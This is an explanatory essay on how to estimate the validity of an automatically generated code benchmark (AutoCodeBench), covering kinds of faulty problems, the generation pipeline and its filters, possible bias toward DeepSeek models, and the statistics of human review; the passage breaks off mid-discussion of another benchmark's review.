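# Checking an automatically built code benchmark by comparing the accuracy of its problems with the best model scores

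## What a code benchmark measures and how its problems can be wrong

A code benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems that researchers use to compare how well language models write software. Each problem comes with automated tests that the model's program must pass. The main result is usually the percentage of problems passed. Until recently, people wrote these problems by hand or collected them from contests and software projects. Language models can now do the whole job. *AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Tencent used models to produce 3,920 problems in 20 programming languages without manual annotation.

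Models and people both sometimes write incorrect benchmark problems. When a model fails a problem, the cause may be a weakness in the model or a mistake in the problem, and the score alone does not show which. One way to check a benchmark is to estimate what share of its problems is correct and compare that with the share the best model solves.

### A problem, its tests and its score

Early evaluations of code models mostly compared a model's output with a reference text, using either exact match or a fuzzy measure of overlap. This penalises correct programs that are written differently from the reference. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the HumanEval benchmark, argued for measuring functional correctness instead. Under this measure, a program counts as correct if it passes a set of unit tests, each of which typically runs the code on one input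 and compares the result with an expected output. The paper argued for this partly because human developers also judge code this way.

Here is a very small problem of this kind. The description reads: "Write a function `february_days(year)` that returns the number of days in February of the given year in the Gregorian calendar." The benchmark's makers have this solution:

```python
def february_days(year):
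    leap = (year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0) or year % 400 == 0
    return 29 if leap else 28
```

and these three tests:

```python
assert february_days(2024) == 29
assert february_days(1900) == 28
assert february_days(2000) == 29
```

The tests follow the leap-year rule. Years divisible by four have a 29 February, except century years not divisible by 400. A program that checks only for divisibility by four gets 1900 wrong, and one that excludes every century year gets 2000 wrong.

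A *problem* consists of a description, a reference solution and tests. The *reference solution* is the program that the makers treat as correct. The *verifier* consists of the tests and the grading code that decide whether a submitted solution passes. The model has to write the function from the description, without seeing the tests.

Larger benchmarks have the same parts. In SWE-bench, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, the description is a real bug report or feature request from an open-source Python project, and the reference solution is the change the project's developers made. The verifier runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second group passes on the old code and should still pass afterward, to check that the change hasn't broken something unrelated.

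The usual score is *pass@1*, the share of problems a model solves with a single attempt each. It is the simplest case of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them pass, the standard estimate, as given in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all problems. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random all fail. With k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n. A model that passes three times in ten attempts has a pass@1 of 30% on that problem, but a pass@5 of about 92%.

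So a model can fail a problem on one attempt even though it is able to solve it. The HumanEval paper shows three problems that one early model had a 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 chance of passing in a single attempt. Some evaluators reduce this noise by repeating the whole benchmark. For DeepSWE, a set of 113 software engineering tasks from the company Datacurve, Epoch AI reports pass@1 as the share of attempts that pass over four full runs.

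### Breaking the example

Suppose the second test expected 29 days for February 1900. This could easily happen if the makers generated the expected outputs with a reference solution that left out the century rule. The problem would then be *mislabelled*, meaning that its tests expect a wrong answer or contradict its description. A correct program would fail, which is a *false rejection*. The program that checks only for divisibility by four would pass, which is a *false acceptance*, the term for any verdict that passes a wrong or incomplete solution. The Decoder, in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, reported a real case from the OpenLibrary project, in which the task description specified one space but the hidden test expected two.

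Suppose the right number is restored and the description is changed to "Write a function that returns the number of days in February of the given year." This description contains nothing false, but it omits the function's name. A solver who names the function `days_in_february` will fail all three tests, because they call `february_days`. This problem is *underspecified*, meaning that its tests require something that the description does not state and that a solver could not reasonably infer.

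OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents almost the same fault in a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so many working solutions crash before the tests can check their behaviour. In another example, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original developers had fixed three separate issues in one change. The tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one. Models often fixed the described issue and failed the tests for the other two.

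The clause about reasonable inference matters because no description states everything. A developer working in a large project can often learn the expected name or format from neighbouring code. When OpenAI later audited another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it therefore gave its investigating agents access to each project's code, so that they could tell ordinary ambiguity from a requirement nobody could have found. The leap-year problem has no surrounding code that a solver could consult.

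An *unsolvable* problem is one that no solver can pass by working from the description alone. There is no sharp line between underspecified and unsolvable problems. Someone might guess `february_days`, but is much less likely to guess the text required by one SWE-bench task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The test checks for the exact wording of a deprecation warning, which the developers had settled on in a discussion the model cannot read. OpenAI called that task nearly impossible. Mislabelled problems are odder, because a solver can sometimes pass one by making the same mistake as its makers.

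The last fault appears if the description is restored and the tests for 1900 and 2000 are replaced with tests for 2023 and 2025. Every expected output is right and the function name is there, but no test checks the century rule, so the careless program passes. HumanEval had this weakness, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem according to *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A later version, HumanEval+, added roughly 764 tests to each problem, which substantially reduced the number of wrong programs that passed.

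A *valid* problem has none of these faults. Its verifier passes every solution that meets the description and fails all others. By this definition, even the original leap-year problem is not valid, since a program that returns 29 for 2024 and 2000 and 28 for every other year passes all three tests. No finite list of examples can rule out every such program. In practice reviewers use a weaker standard, and it is worth checking which one. Those who examined AutoCodeBench, for instance, accepted tests that missed some boundary cases as long as the tests themselves were correct.

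### Which faults lower scores and which raise them

For each version of the example, the table shows what happens to a correct program and to the careless one that checks only for divisibility by four.

| Version of the problem | Correct program | Careless program |
|---|---|---|
| Original | passes | fails |
| Mislabelled (29 days expected for 1900) | fails | passes |
| Underspecified (function name missing) | fails unless the name happens to match | fails |
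| Weak tests (2023, 2024 and 2025 only) | passes | passes |

Underspecified problems lower scores by causing false rejections, and weak tests raise them by causing false acceptances. A mislabelled problem mostly lowers scores, but it can also reward a model for a wrong answer. Faults outside the problem text also affect scores. OpenAI found that some SWE-bench tests failed regardless of the solution because the software environment had not been set up properly.

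These errors need not cancel out. Let q be the share of a model's submissions that are really correct, r the share of correct submissions that the verifier rejects, and a the share of wrong submissions that it accepts. The measured score is then

q(1 − r) + (1 − q)a.

An audit that Datacurve ran on SWE-Bench Pro gives plausible values for r and a. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company drew 30 tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether each solution worked. According to the judge, the verifiers rejected 24% of correct solutions (r) and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones (a). Datacurve makes a competing benchmark, and the judge can err too, so these figures are best treated as illustrative. With those rates, a model that is right 80% of the time would score about 62%, and a model that is right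 10% of the time would score about 15%. The faults raise the scores of models that are right less than about 26% of the time and lower the scores of models above that level, so the benchmark understates the gap between weak and strong models.

This calculation assumes that the same error rates apply to every model, which is surely too simple. Errors are concentrated in particular problems, and they depend on what the models submit.

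### Problem accuracy and verdict accuracy

The accuracy of a benchmark can mean two things. *Problem accuracy* is the share of its problems that reviewers judge valid. *Verdict accuracy* is the share of individual pass or fail decisions that are right. The two can differ. For example, the version of the leap-year problem with weak tests is invalid, so it lowers problem accuracy, but if nine out of ten models implement the century rule, nine of its ten verdicts are correct.

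The literature uses "verifier accuracy" in two senses. *Scattered Forest Search* (2024) uses it for how often tests that a model wrote itself agree with the true tests about whether a program is correct. The model's tests were wrong 33.75% of the time. Ma and colleagues define it for each problem, where a test suite scores 1 if it rejects every known wrong solution and 0 if it accepts any of them.

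The choice of measure makes a very large difference. Ma and colleagues built a method for generating tests and tried it on contest problems with an average of about 37 wrong human submissions each. The tests had a detection rate of 90.62%, meaning that they caught about nine in ten wrong submissions, but a verifier accuracy of 32.58%, meaning that they caught every wrong submission for about a third of the problems. If the misses were independent, verifier accuracy would be only about 3%. It is presumably higher because the misses cluster on certain problems. Neither number measures how often the tests reject correct submissions.

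Even when accuracy means how often a verifier's verdicts are right, a single percentage can mislead. If 80% of submissions are wrong, a verifier that fails everything is right 80% of the time. *VerifierBench* (2026) avoids this by adding the percentage of correct cases passed to the percentage of wrong cases failed and subtracting 100, which gives such a verifier a score of 0. Reporting the two rates separately gives more information. *Veritas* (2026) tests verifiers that AI agents wrote for 33 tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench. Depending on the agent, these verifiers accepted only 30% to 52% of the reference solutions that the official tests accept, with a missing verdict counted as an error, but rejected 64% to 100% of submissions that did nothing.

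### Hard or broken?

When models fail a third of a machine-written benchmark, the problems may be hard or they may be broken. People who build benchmarks seem prone to assume they are hard. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a paper on coding agents that rebuild old software, reports 28 defects in the researchers' own verifiers. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model. Of the 28 defects, 24 were false rejections and only two were false acceptances. I would not read too much into that ratio, because a false acceptance shows up as a pass, which people have little reason to check.

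The *performance ceiling* of a benchmark is the share of its problems that at least one model in a tested set solves. Chou and colleagues compared this ceiling with problem accuracy in six of AutoCodeBench's languages. Reviewers judged 87.6% of the problems correct, while the tested models together solved 66.9%. Faulty problems therefore seem too few to explain all the failures, and at least 20.7% of the problems appear to be correct but unsolved by any tested model. This figure is a minimum because some of the solved problems may be faulty, which would leave more of the correct ones unsolved. It also depends on the reviewers' judgement of what counts as correct.

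## How a model-written benchmark is generated and where errors enter

AutoCodeBench's problems come from a pipeline that Chou and colleagues call AutoCodeGen. A model writes a program and some inputs for it, a computer runs the program to get the expected outputs, and the model writes the description last, although a person writing an exercise by hand would normally start with it. AutoCodeGen's order rules out some errors and makes others more likely, mainly mismatches between the description and the tests. When people reviewed the finished problems, incomplete descriptions were the most common fault.

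### From a code snippet to a problem

The source code comes from Stack-Edu, a collection of educational code filtered from public GitHub repositories. Chou and colleagues gave snippets to DeepSeek-V3-0324, a general-purpose language model, and asked for a self-contained function that kept the core logic. The model removed plots, file access and unused functions, replaced outside systems with simulated ones, and made very simple code harder and very complex code easier. The resulting function is the reference solution. It can differ a lot from the original snippet, so the fact that people wrote and used the original is only weak evidence that the solution is correct.

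In the same response, the model writes two functions that supply test inputs. The public one has a few basic cases, which later appear in the description as examples. The private one, used for grading, has at least seven cases, including edge cases such as empty inputs. Both functions only call the solution on fixed inputs and print the results, so neither contains expected outputs yet.

The pipeline then runs this code in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, and collects what it prints. DeepSeek-V3 combines the inputs and outputs into assert statements like those in the leap-year example, with instructions not to invent or change test cases. The pipeline then runs the solution again to confirm that it passes the assembled tests.

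The earlier dataset KodCode used expected outputs written directly by a model. Chou and colleagues avoided this simpler method because models often get the outputs wrong on difficult problems. A model may write a correct program for a long calculation but make a mistake when it works out the result itself.

DeepSeek-V3 writes the description only at this point, given the solution and both sets of tests. Chou and colleagues had noticed that models often left out essential details here, such as the name of the function that the tests call, so they set six requirements. The description must name the programming language, state the task unambiguously, name every function and class that the tests use, define the input and output formats, include the public tests as examples, and give no hints about the solution.

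The ban on hints conflicts with the other requirements. The instructions also tell the model to leave out unnecessary details and to reveal no test cases beyond the examples. If a private test expects a particular error message for an empty input, the description has to state that message, but the model could easily treat it as a detail to hide.

One reason Chou and colleagues give for writing the tests first is that the model can infer the permitted inputs from them. In their example, the solution adds two numbers. If all the test inputs are non-negative integers, the model describes a function for non-negative integers, and if some are decimals, it describes one for floating-point numbers. This helps the description fit the tests, but it also means nobody independently decides what the function should do.

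### What running the code guarantees

Suppose DeepSeek-V3 had produced the careless version of the leap-year function, along with a few test inputs:

```python
def february_days(year):
    return 29 if year % 4 == 0 else 28

for year in [2024, 2023, 1900]:
    print(year, february_days(year))
```

The sandbox prints 29 for the year 1900, and the model turns this into a test that expects 29. The second run confirms that the solution passes. Whether the problem is valid depends on the description. If the model follows the code literally and describes a calendar with a leap year every four years, the problem is valid, since that is the Julian calendar. If the model relies on the function's name and asks for the Gregorian calendar, the problem is mislabelled.

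Let R be the reference solution and x₁, …, xₙ the test inputs. The expected outputs are R(x₁), …, R(xₙ), and a submission S passes if S(xᵢ) = R(xᵢ) for every i. If R is deterministic, it passes its own tests whether or not it is correct. Running R to generate the expected outputs therefore guarantees that the tests agree with R, but not that either agrees with the problem description.

Chou and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully ensure the quality of the problems or the completeness of the tests. Their claim that the sandbox provides strong guarantees about the correctness of the solutions seems overstated, because a program can run successfully, meaning it finishes without crashing, and still compute the wrong thing.

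One problem printed in their paper shows how this can go wrong. It asks for a JavaScript function that converts an octal number (base 8) to binary. Each octal digit corresponds to three binary digits, so 123 becomes 001 010 011. According to the description, the output should keep leading zeros; for instance, 7 should return 111 "and not 111". But one of the problem's examples converts 123 to 1010011, without the leading zeros. The table compares the expected outputs with those from the two most natural readings.

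| Octal input | Expected output | Keep all zeros | Drop leading zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 111 | 111 | 111 |
| 123 | 1010011 | 001010011 | 1010011 |
| 0 | 0 | 000 | 0 |
| 0000 | ten zeros | twelve zeros | 0 |

Neither reading passes every test. The expected outputs for valid inputs all fit a program that pads every digit except the first to three places, which is probably what the reference solution does. The sandbox recorded this behaviour accurately, but the description omits it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 dropped the leading zeros and failed on 0000. Chou and colleagues present this failure as an example of a logic error by the model.

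In another of the paper's examples, a Go problem defines a data type called `TreeNode` and asks for a function that uses it. Opus 4.1 wrote the function without repeating the definition, which the paper classifies as missing functionality. But a solver could reasonably assume that the grading code supplies a type already defined in the description.

### Translated problems

AutoCodeGen built problems from scratch in only six languages: Python, C++, Java, JavaScript, Go and Shell. For the other 14, Chou and colleagues had a model translate problems they had generated but not used. The model translated Python problems into R, Ruby, Elixir, Julia, Swift and Racket; Java problems into Scala, C#, Kotlin and Dart; JavaScript problems into PHP and TypeScript; Shell problems into Perl; and C++ problems into Rust. These 14 languages account for 2,787 of the 3,920 problems, or 71%.

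The model has to translate the description, the solution and the tests, and the translations can be inconsistent with each other. For example, `-7 % 3` equals 2 in Python but -1 in Swift, so a test that keeps the Python answer may be wrong for a Swift program that follows the description in the ordinary way. Running the translated solution would expose the conflict if the solution used Swift's operator, but not if it reproduced Python's behaviour and the description merely asked for "the remainder". The translated problems went through the same filters as the rest, but the human reviewers looked only at the six original languages.

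### The three filters

The first filter removes easy problems. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a moderately capable coding model, attempts each problem ten times, and the pipeline discards any problem the model solves all ten times. This removed 25.1% of the Python problems.

The second filter is a critic, DeepSeek-R1-0528, which is a model trained to reason at length before answering. It reads the description and the tests, and the pipeline keeps only problems whose tests it judges to be accurate and consistent with the description. In the preprint, Chou and colleagues list seven checks:

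- whether names and signatures match the description
- whether any test is random or impossible to reproduce
- whether the tests address the stated purpose of the problem
- whether they handle numerical precision properly
- whether they catch exceptions in a way that hides real errors
- whether they require anything beyond the description
- whether they are comprehensive.

The prompt in the later conference version drops the check for comprehensiveness and adds one for tests that cannot run and another for any remaining defects.

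The critic assumes that the description is correct, so it is poor at catching contradictory descriptions, and it missed the octal problem. The published English prompt is also inconsistent about how to record a fault. In its example answer, "true" means the critic found a naming mismatch, but the instructions below treat "false" as a failed check. A capable model can probably work out what the prompt means, but the inconsistency is an avoidable source of mistakes.

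The third filter is meant to keep the problems varied. DeepSeek-V3 assigns each problem to a category, such as string processing or network programming, and the pipeline draws from each category in turn. This filter does not check whether the problems are correct.

### Why removing easy problems concentrates faulty ones

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 generated problems are unsolvable and that the first filter removes 251 problems, matching the rate for Python. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite solved each of those 251 in all ten attempts, so none of them is unsolvable. All 50 unsolvable problems remain among the other 749, and their share rises from 5.0% to 6.7%. In general, if a filter removes a share e of the problems, all of them solvable, an unsolvable share of u becomes u/(1 − e).

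Unsolvable problems make up a larger share of the hard problems than of the whole benchmark. Chou and colleagues class a problem as hard if DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite failed all ten attempts, and 2,428 of the 3,920 problems in the finished benchmark are hard. If 6.7% of the benchmark were unsolvable, all of those problems would be classed as hard and would make up about 10.8% of that class.

The filter can make other faults rarer. Problems with weak tests are easier to pass, so the filter is more likely to remove them. It also removes a mislabelled problem if DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite makes the same mistake as the reference solution in all ten attempts. The faulty problems that remain therefore tend to be those whose tests reject correct solutions.

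The effect also varies by language. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite is weak in less common languages, so many easy problems remain in them. This seems to be why Claude Opus 4.1 solved 86.9% of the Elixir problems but only 42.3% of the Python ones.

When the same team built a training set from leftover problems, they removed those that DeepSeek-V3 solved in more than 80% or fewer than 40% of its attempts, partly to ensure that the remaining problems were solvable. The makers of a difficult benchmark can't easily do the same, because removing problems with low solve rates would remove valid hard problems along with broken ones.

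### Scores after each filter

To see how the filters affected different models, Chou and colleagues sampled 3,600 problems in the six original languages and measured pass@1 at each stage. They tested the two DeepSeek models, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

| Model | Before filtering | After removing easy problems | After the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.4% | 31.6% | 38.7% |
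| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9% | 28.7% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.1% | 25.7% | 31.6% |
| o3 | 46.4% | 28.1% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 39.9% | 17.1% | 22.0% |

The paper does not give the number of problems left at each stage, but the scores limit what those numbers could be if the team followed the same sample throughout. Gemini's score fell from 51.4% to 31.6% after the first filter, so the filter must have removed at least 29% of the problems, even if Gemini had solved all the removed ones.

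A similar calculation works for the critic. Of every 100 problems that survived the first filter, Qwen solved 17.1 on average. Discarding problems cannot increase the number it solved, so if it solved 22.0% of the remaining problems, at most 17.1/0.220 ≈ 78 remained. The critic therefore discarded at least 22 of every 100 problems.

Every model's score rose after the critic discarded problems, so the discarded problems were ones that models mostly failed. This should happen whether the critic removed broken problems or valid but hard ones. A critic that cannot solve a problem may mistake correct expected outputs for errors in the tests.

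If the critic had removed only problems that none of the models passed, every score would have risen by the same factor. The actual factors are close together, from 1.22 for Gemini to 1.29 for Qwen, so all five models probably failed most of the discarded problems. But if at most 77.7 of every 100 problems remained, Gemini solved at most 30.1 of those, compared with 31.6 of the original 100, so the critic must have removed at least 1.5 problems that Gemini had solved. Those problems were solvable, although they may have had other faults, such as weak tests.

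None of this distinguishes broken problems from hard ones that all five models failed. People would have to review a sample of the discarded problems to tell the two apart, and Chou and colleagues report no such review.

Repairing problems gives clearer evidence than discarding them, because the hard ones stay in the benchmark. Tencent later released *AutoCodeBench-V2*, which contains 1,000 problems refined using leading proprietary models and the sandbox. An update on 17 February 2026 fixed several bugs, and all models' scores improved. If the update repaired problems rather than dropping or simplifying them, then faults that survived a second round of refinement had caused some of the earlier failures.

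### Bias towards DeepSeek models

A model can have an advantage on a benchmark that a related model wrote. The problems may suit its usual approach, and it may make the same errors that led to a mislabelled problem. With the octal problem, for instance, a model that happened to leave the first digit unpadded would pass.

Chou and colleagues expected some bias of this kind, since DeepSeek-V3 writes the problems and DeepSeek-R1 judges them. They used only DeepSeek models in these steps so that the bias would not extend to other model families. To offset the bias, they also chose a DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, for the difficulty filter. Problems that suit DeepSeek models should be easier for this model too, so the filter should remove more of them.

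The scores are roughly consistent with this. The difficulty filter lowered DeepSeek-V3's score by 21.4 points, DeepSeek-R1's by 20.2, Gemini's by 19.8 and o3's by 18.3. The critic then raised DeepSeek-R1's score the most, by 7.5 points, but Gemini and o3 gained nearly as much, and DeepSeek-V3 gained less than either. The only change in the ranking over the two filters was that o3 overtook DeepSeek-V3. The team concluded that the pipeline may favour DeepSeek models, but that the effect is minimal.

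This is reasonable evidence that the filters do not favour DeepSeek much. It is weaker evidence about whether writing the problems favoured DeepSeek, because they were written before the first measurement. One could test this by running the same pipeline with another company's model and comparing the rankings on the two sets of problems.

The first column is evidence against a large advantage for DeepSeek-V3. It solved only 47.1% of the unfiltered problems and came third out of five, even though it had written the reference solutions. It had a code snippet to work from when it wrote the solutions, but only the description when it tried to solve the problems. Missing information in the descriptions could account for some of its failures.

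### Other ways to obtain trusted answers

AutoCodeGen relies on a single program for its expected outputs, whereas *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses two programs to check each problem. The system creates programming-contest problems by changing the conditions of an existing one. A model writes the description, an efficient reference solution and a brute-force solution, which is slower but simpler and therefore less likely to be wrong. The system accepts a problem only if the two programs give consistent answers on every test, except where the brute-force program runs out of time.

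This check filtered out 27% of the problems and raised the share of correct reference solutions from 86% to 94%. Out of 100 generated problems, 73 would remain, about 69 with correct solutions and four with wrong ones. The check therefore removes roughly ten of the 14 wrong solutions, but it also discards about 17 correct ones, perhaps because the brute-force program was wrong. That loss is worth accepting when problems are easy to generate.

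Comparing two programs can expose a wrong reference solution, which rerunning one program cannot do. The comparison misses the error if the model misunderstands the problem in the same way when writing both programs. It also requires a problem with a simple brute-force solution. Contest problems usually have one, but it is harder to see what it would be for another AutoCodeBench problem, which asks for a camera system for a game engine.

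Chou and colleagues suggest a different improvement, in which increasingly capable models would check each problem two or three times. However, Zhou and colleagues found that when o3 rated the quality of generated problems, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of human experts, but 0.72 with those of GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. This result may not apply to checks for correctness, which is less a matter of taste than quality is. But if models also tend to miss the same errors, a second model's agreement with the first is weaker evidence that a problem is correct than it seems.

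*AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) describes a pipeline for security problems in which models write both the ordinary tests and the attacks that try to break a submitted program. The researchers compared the results with tests that experts had written for an existing benchmark, BaxBench, and found close agreement. They also checked problems by hand. *AutoBaxBuilder* reports that a new problem takes under two hours and costs less than $10, and estimates that the pipeline cuts human effort by a factor of 12, including manual checking. The comparison supports the method in general, but a new problem has no expert-written tests to compare against, so the manual check still matters.

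In *Code2Bench* (2025), models implement a function from its signature and a short description. The problems come from real code repositories, and software generates many test inputs. *Code2Bench* requires 100% branch coverage, so the tests together must take every path at each decision point in the code. This prevents the tests from ignoring part of the reference solution, but it cannot reveal that a part is missing. For example, the years 2023 and 2024 cover both branches of the careless leap-year function without revealing what it lacks.

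## Measuring the share of correct problems by human review

Someone has to read a problem to check whether its description leaves something out, because running the reference solution against its own tests cannot reveal this. Chou and colleagues had people review problems in six of AutoCodeBench's languages, which gave the 87.6% figure. This probably overestimates the share of valid problems, because the reviewers accepted weak tests and worked with advice from the model that had already approved the problems. Reviews of two other benchmarks gave 98.2% and 85%, but those reviewers were checking for different faults.

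### The review of AutoCodeBench

Six professional annotators reviewed problems in Python, C++, Java, JavaScript, Go and Shell. For each problem, a custom interface showed the description, the tests and an analysis by DeepSeek-R1, which had served as the critic in the pipeline. The annotator then marked the problem as valid or invalid.

Chou and colleagues list five defects the annotators looked for: names or types that do not match the description, random or unrepeatable tests, tests that contradict the description, mishandled numerical precision, and tests for cases that the description does not address. The annotators assumed that the description was correct and judged the tests against it. They also accepted tests that missed some boundary cases.

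| Language | Problems in the benchmark | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 196 | 83.5% |
| C++ | 186 | 88.0% |
| Java | 188 | 86.0% |
| JavaScript | 184 | 89.0% |
| Go | 191 | 86.0% |
| Shell | 188 | 93.3% |

The overall figure of 87.6% is the plain average of the six. Weighting each language by its number of problems gives the same result.

The most common fault was an incomplete description, ahead of logical errors in descriptions and errors in tests. Sometimes the tests called a function or class that the description never named. In other cases they expected specific text for an edge case, such as an error message, that the description did not give. Both omissions cause false rejections. Chou and colleagues saw similar omissions in BigCodeBench, which people annotated by hand, so this weakness is not limited to machine-written benchmarks.

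It is a little surprising that missing names remained despite both the writing instructions and the critic. A short script could catch many of these cases without a reviewer by searching each description for the names that the tests call. Unstated error messages are harder to find automatically, because a solver might reasonably infer some of them.

### What the percentage measures

Of the four versions of the leap-year problem, an annotator applying this standard should reject the one that expects 29 days for February 1900 and the one that omits the function's name. The original passes, and so does the version with weak tests, since all its expected outputs are right. The 87.6% therefore mainly estimates the share of problems free of false rejection. It barely measures false acceptance, so the share of problems with neither fault must be lower if the annotators' other judgements were right.

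A solver has only the description to go on, so it makes sense to assume that the description is correct, but this assumption can hide a mistake that the description and tests share. Suppose a description asks for the Gregorian calendar but says that every fourth year is a leap year, and the tests expect 29 days in February 1900. An annotator could approve the problem because the tests match the description, but a solver who used the real Gregorian rule would fail. The annotators do not seem to have applied the assumption strictly, because they reported some logical errors in descriptions.

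Some faults, such as a missing function name, are also much easier to spot than a wrong expected output. An AutoCodeBench problem has 9.6 tests on average, and the interface, as Chou and colleagues describe it, did not include the reference solution or any model's attempt. To confirm an expected output, an annotator had to work it out by hand or write a program. In the octal problem, for instance, an annotator would have to calculate what the description requires to see that an output of ten zeros is wrong. This difference in effort may partly explain why incomplete descriptions were the most common fault recorded.

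The review did not cover the 14 translated languages, which make up 71% of the benchmark. The translated problems could be less accurate than the reviewed ones, because translation can introduce errors. They could also be more accurate, because the difficulty filter left more easy problems in some of these languages, and easy problems are less likely to be broken. The accuracy of the whole benchmark would be about 82% if 80% of the translated problems were correct, and about 93% if 95% were.

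### Sample size and sampling error

Neither version of the paper gives the number of problems reviewed, the number of annotators who read each one, or how often they agreed. Assuming one answer per problem, none of the percentages for the six languages could come from a review of every problem in the finished benchmark. For example, the benchmark has 196 Python problems, and approving 163 of them would give 83.2% while approving 164 would give 83.7%, but the reported figure is 83.5%.

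A sample of 200 problems per language fits the percentages much better, since five of the six then correspond to whole numbers of problems, such as 167 for Python and 176 for C++. Shell's 93.3% does not, but it would match 182 out of 195. Six of the translated languages have exactly 200 problems, so the team may have aimed for 200 per language, reviewed that set, and dropped a few problems afterward.

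If so, the finished benchmark could be more accurate than the set the annotators read. The six languages now have 1,133 problems, 67 fewer than 1,200. Accuracy would be about 93% if all 67 dropped problems were faulty, and about 87% if all were valid.

The size of the sample also determines how much a result could vary by chance. If reviewers pick n problems at random from a large set and approve a share p of them, the usual 95% margin of error is

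1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For 86% measured on 190 problems, this gives 4.9 percentage points either way.

This margin applies if the 190 problems are a sample from a much larger set, such as all the Java problems the pipeline could produce. AutoCodeBench itself contains only 188 Java problems, so reviewing all of them would remove sampling error from an estimate for the benchmark, although the reviewers could still make mistakes. Reviewing only 50 would leave a margin of about 8 points. For all six languages together, with 200 problems each, the margin for the pipeline would be about 1.9 points.

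The differences between languages are hard to interpret for the same reason. With samples of about 200, a chi-squared test of whether all six languages have the same underlying accuracy gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the spread from 83.5% for Python to 93.3% for Shell could be due to chance. If each of the six annotators took one language, as would be natural, the spread could also come from some annotators being stricter than others.

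### Advice from the model that filtered the problems

DeepSeek-R1's analysis gave a true or false answer for each of eight rules on a checklist, with a justification of 20 to 40 words in Chinese, and ended with an overall verdict. Chou and colleagues print a single prompt for both this step and the critic filter. The filter had kept only problems R1 approved, so the annotators must have seen mostly favourable analyses, unless a second run of the model gave different verdicts. The annotators still rejected about one problem in eight, so they did not simply copy the model.

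However, R1 was a poor choice for helping annotators review this set of problems. R1 had already missed any faults that remained, and its analysis would often justify the faulty test. An annotator convinced by that analysis would miss the fault too, making the measured accuracy too high.

It is hard to say how large the effect was, because the best evidence comes from somewhat different tasks. The closest is *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), an experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged model-written assertions like the ones in the leap-year tests. They correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-language explanations did not help overall. The experiment varied the explanations but did not show participants a model's verdict,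 so it does not directly measure how an opinion like R1's changes a reviewer's answer.

Other experiments do suggest that such an opinion would matter. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) summarises earlier findings that explanations can make people rely more on an AI whether or not it is right, and that people rely on it more when its output takes a lot of effort to check, as working out ten expected outputs by hand does. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports that crowdworkers labelling deliberately ambiguous material drifted towards suggestions they had already seen, an effect called anchoring. It leaves open whether experts would be less affected. I expect a smaller effect for code, where an annotator can often calculate the correct answer.

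A simple model gives a sense of how much missed faults could matter. Let v be the true share of valid problems, a the share of valid problems that reviewers approve, and m the share of invalid problems that they approve by mistake. The measured accuracy is

y = av + m(1 − v),

so the true share is v = (y − m) / (a − m). The table applies this to AutoCodeBench's 87.6%, taking "valid" in the annotators' sense.

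| Valid problems approved (a) | Invalid problems approved (m) | True share of valid problems (v) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 87.6% |
| 100% | 30% | 82.3% |
| 100% | 51% | 74.7% |
| 95% | 0% | 92.2% |

The third row uses the rate at which programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study misjudged incorrect assertions. AutoCodeBench's annotators cannot also have matched those programmers on correct items, because the programmers approved only 74% of correct assertions and a smaller share of incorrect ones, while the annotators approved 87.6% of all problems. The last row shows that annotators who are too strict would make the measured accuracy too low.

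A simple way to reduce the influence of the model's advice is to have annotators judge each problem before seeing it. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled text in several languages, used this order, and the model's judgements could still help annotators find examples they had overlooked. A benchmark review could record each annotator's answer before and after showing the model's analysis, and the number of changed answers would measure the model's influence. This takes more effort, because annotators have to think through every problem unaided.

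Using a different model as the adviser would also help, and using several would help more. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested automated auditors on 17 bioinformatics tasks in which experts had corrected 24 faults. The best single model exactly identified 13 of the faults, while five models together identified 20. One defect it describes, a reference program that filtered the data in a way the instructions never mentioned, closely resembles AutoCodeBench's most common fault. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), however, even pooled reviews from more than one model matched only 56.7% of the errors that the researchers had planted in model-written work.

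### The reviews of UniCode and SciCodePile

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a more intensive review for *UniCode*, a benchmark of programming-contest problems that models create by changing existing ones. Five experts, each with more than five years' experience and a rating of at least 2100 (master level) on the contest site Codeforces, reviewed 113 of the 492 problems under a blinded protocol. They spent 10 to 20 minutes on each problem. At that pace, reviewing 1,200 AutoCodeBench problems would take 200 to 400 hours.

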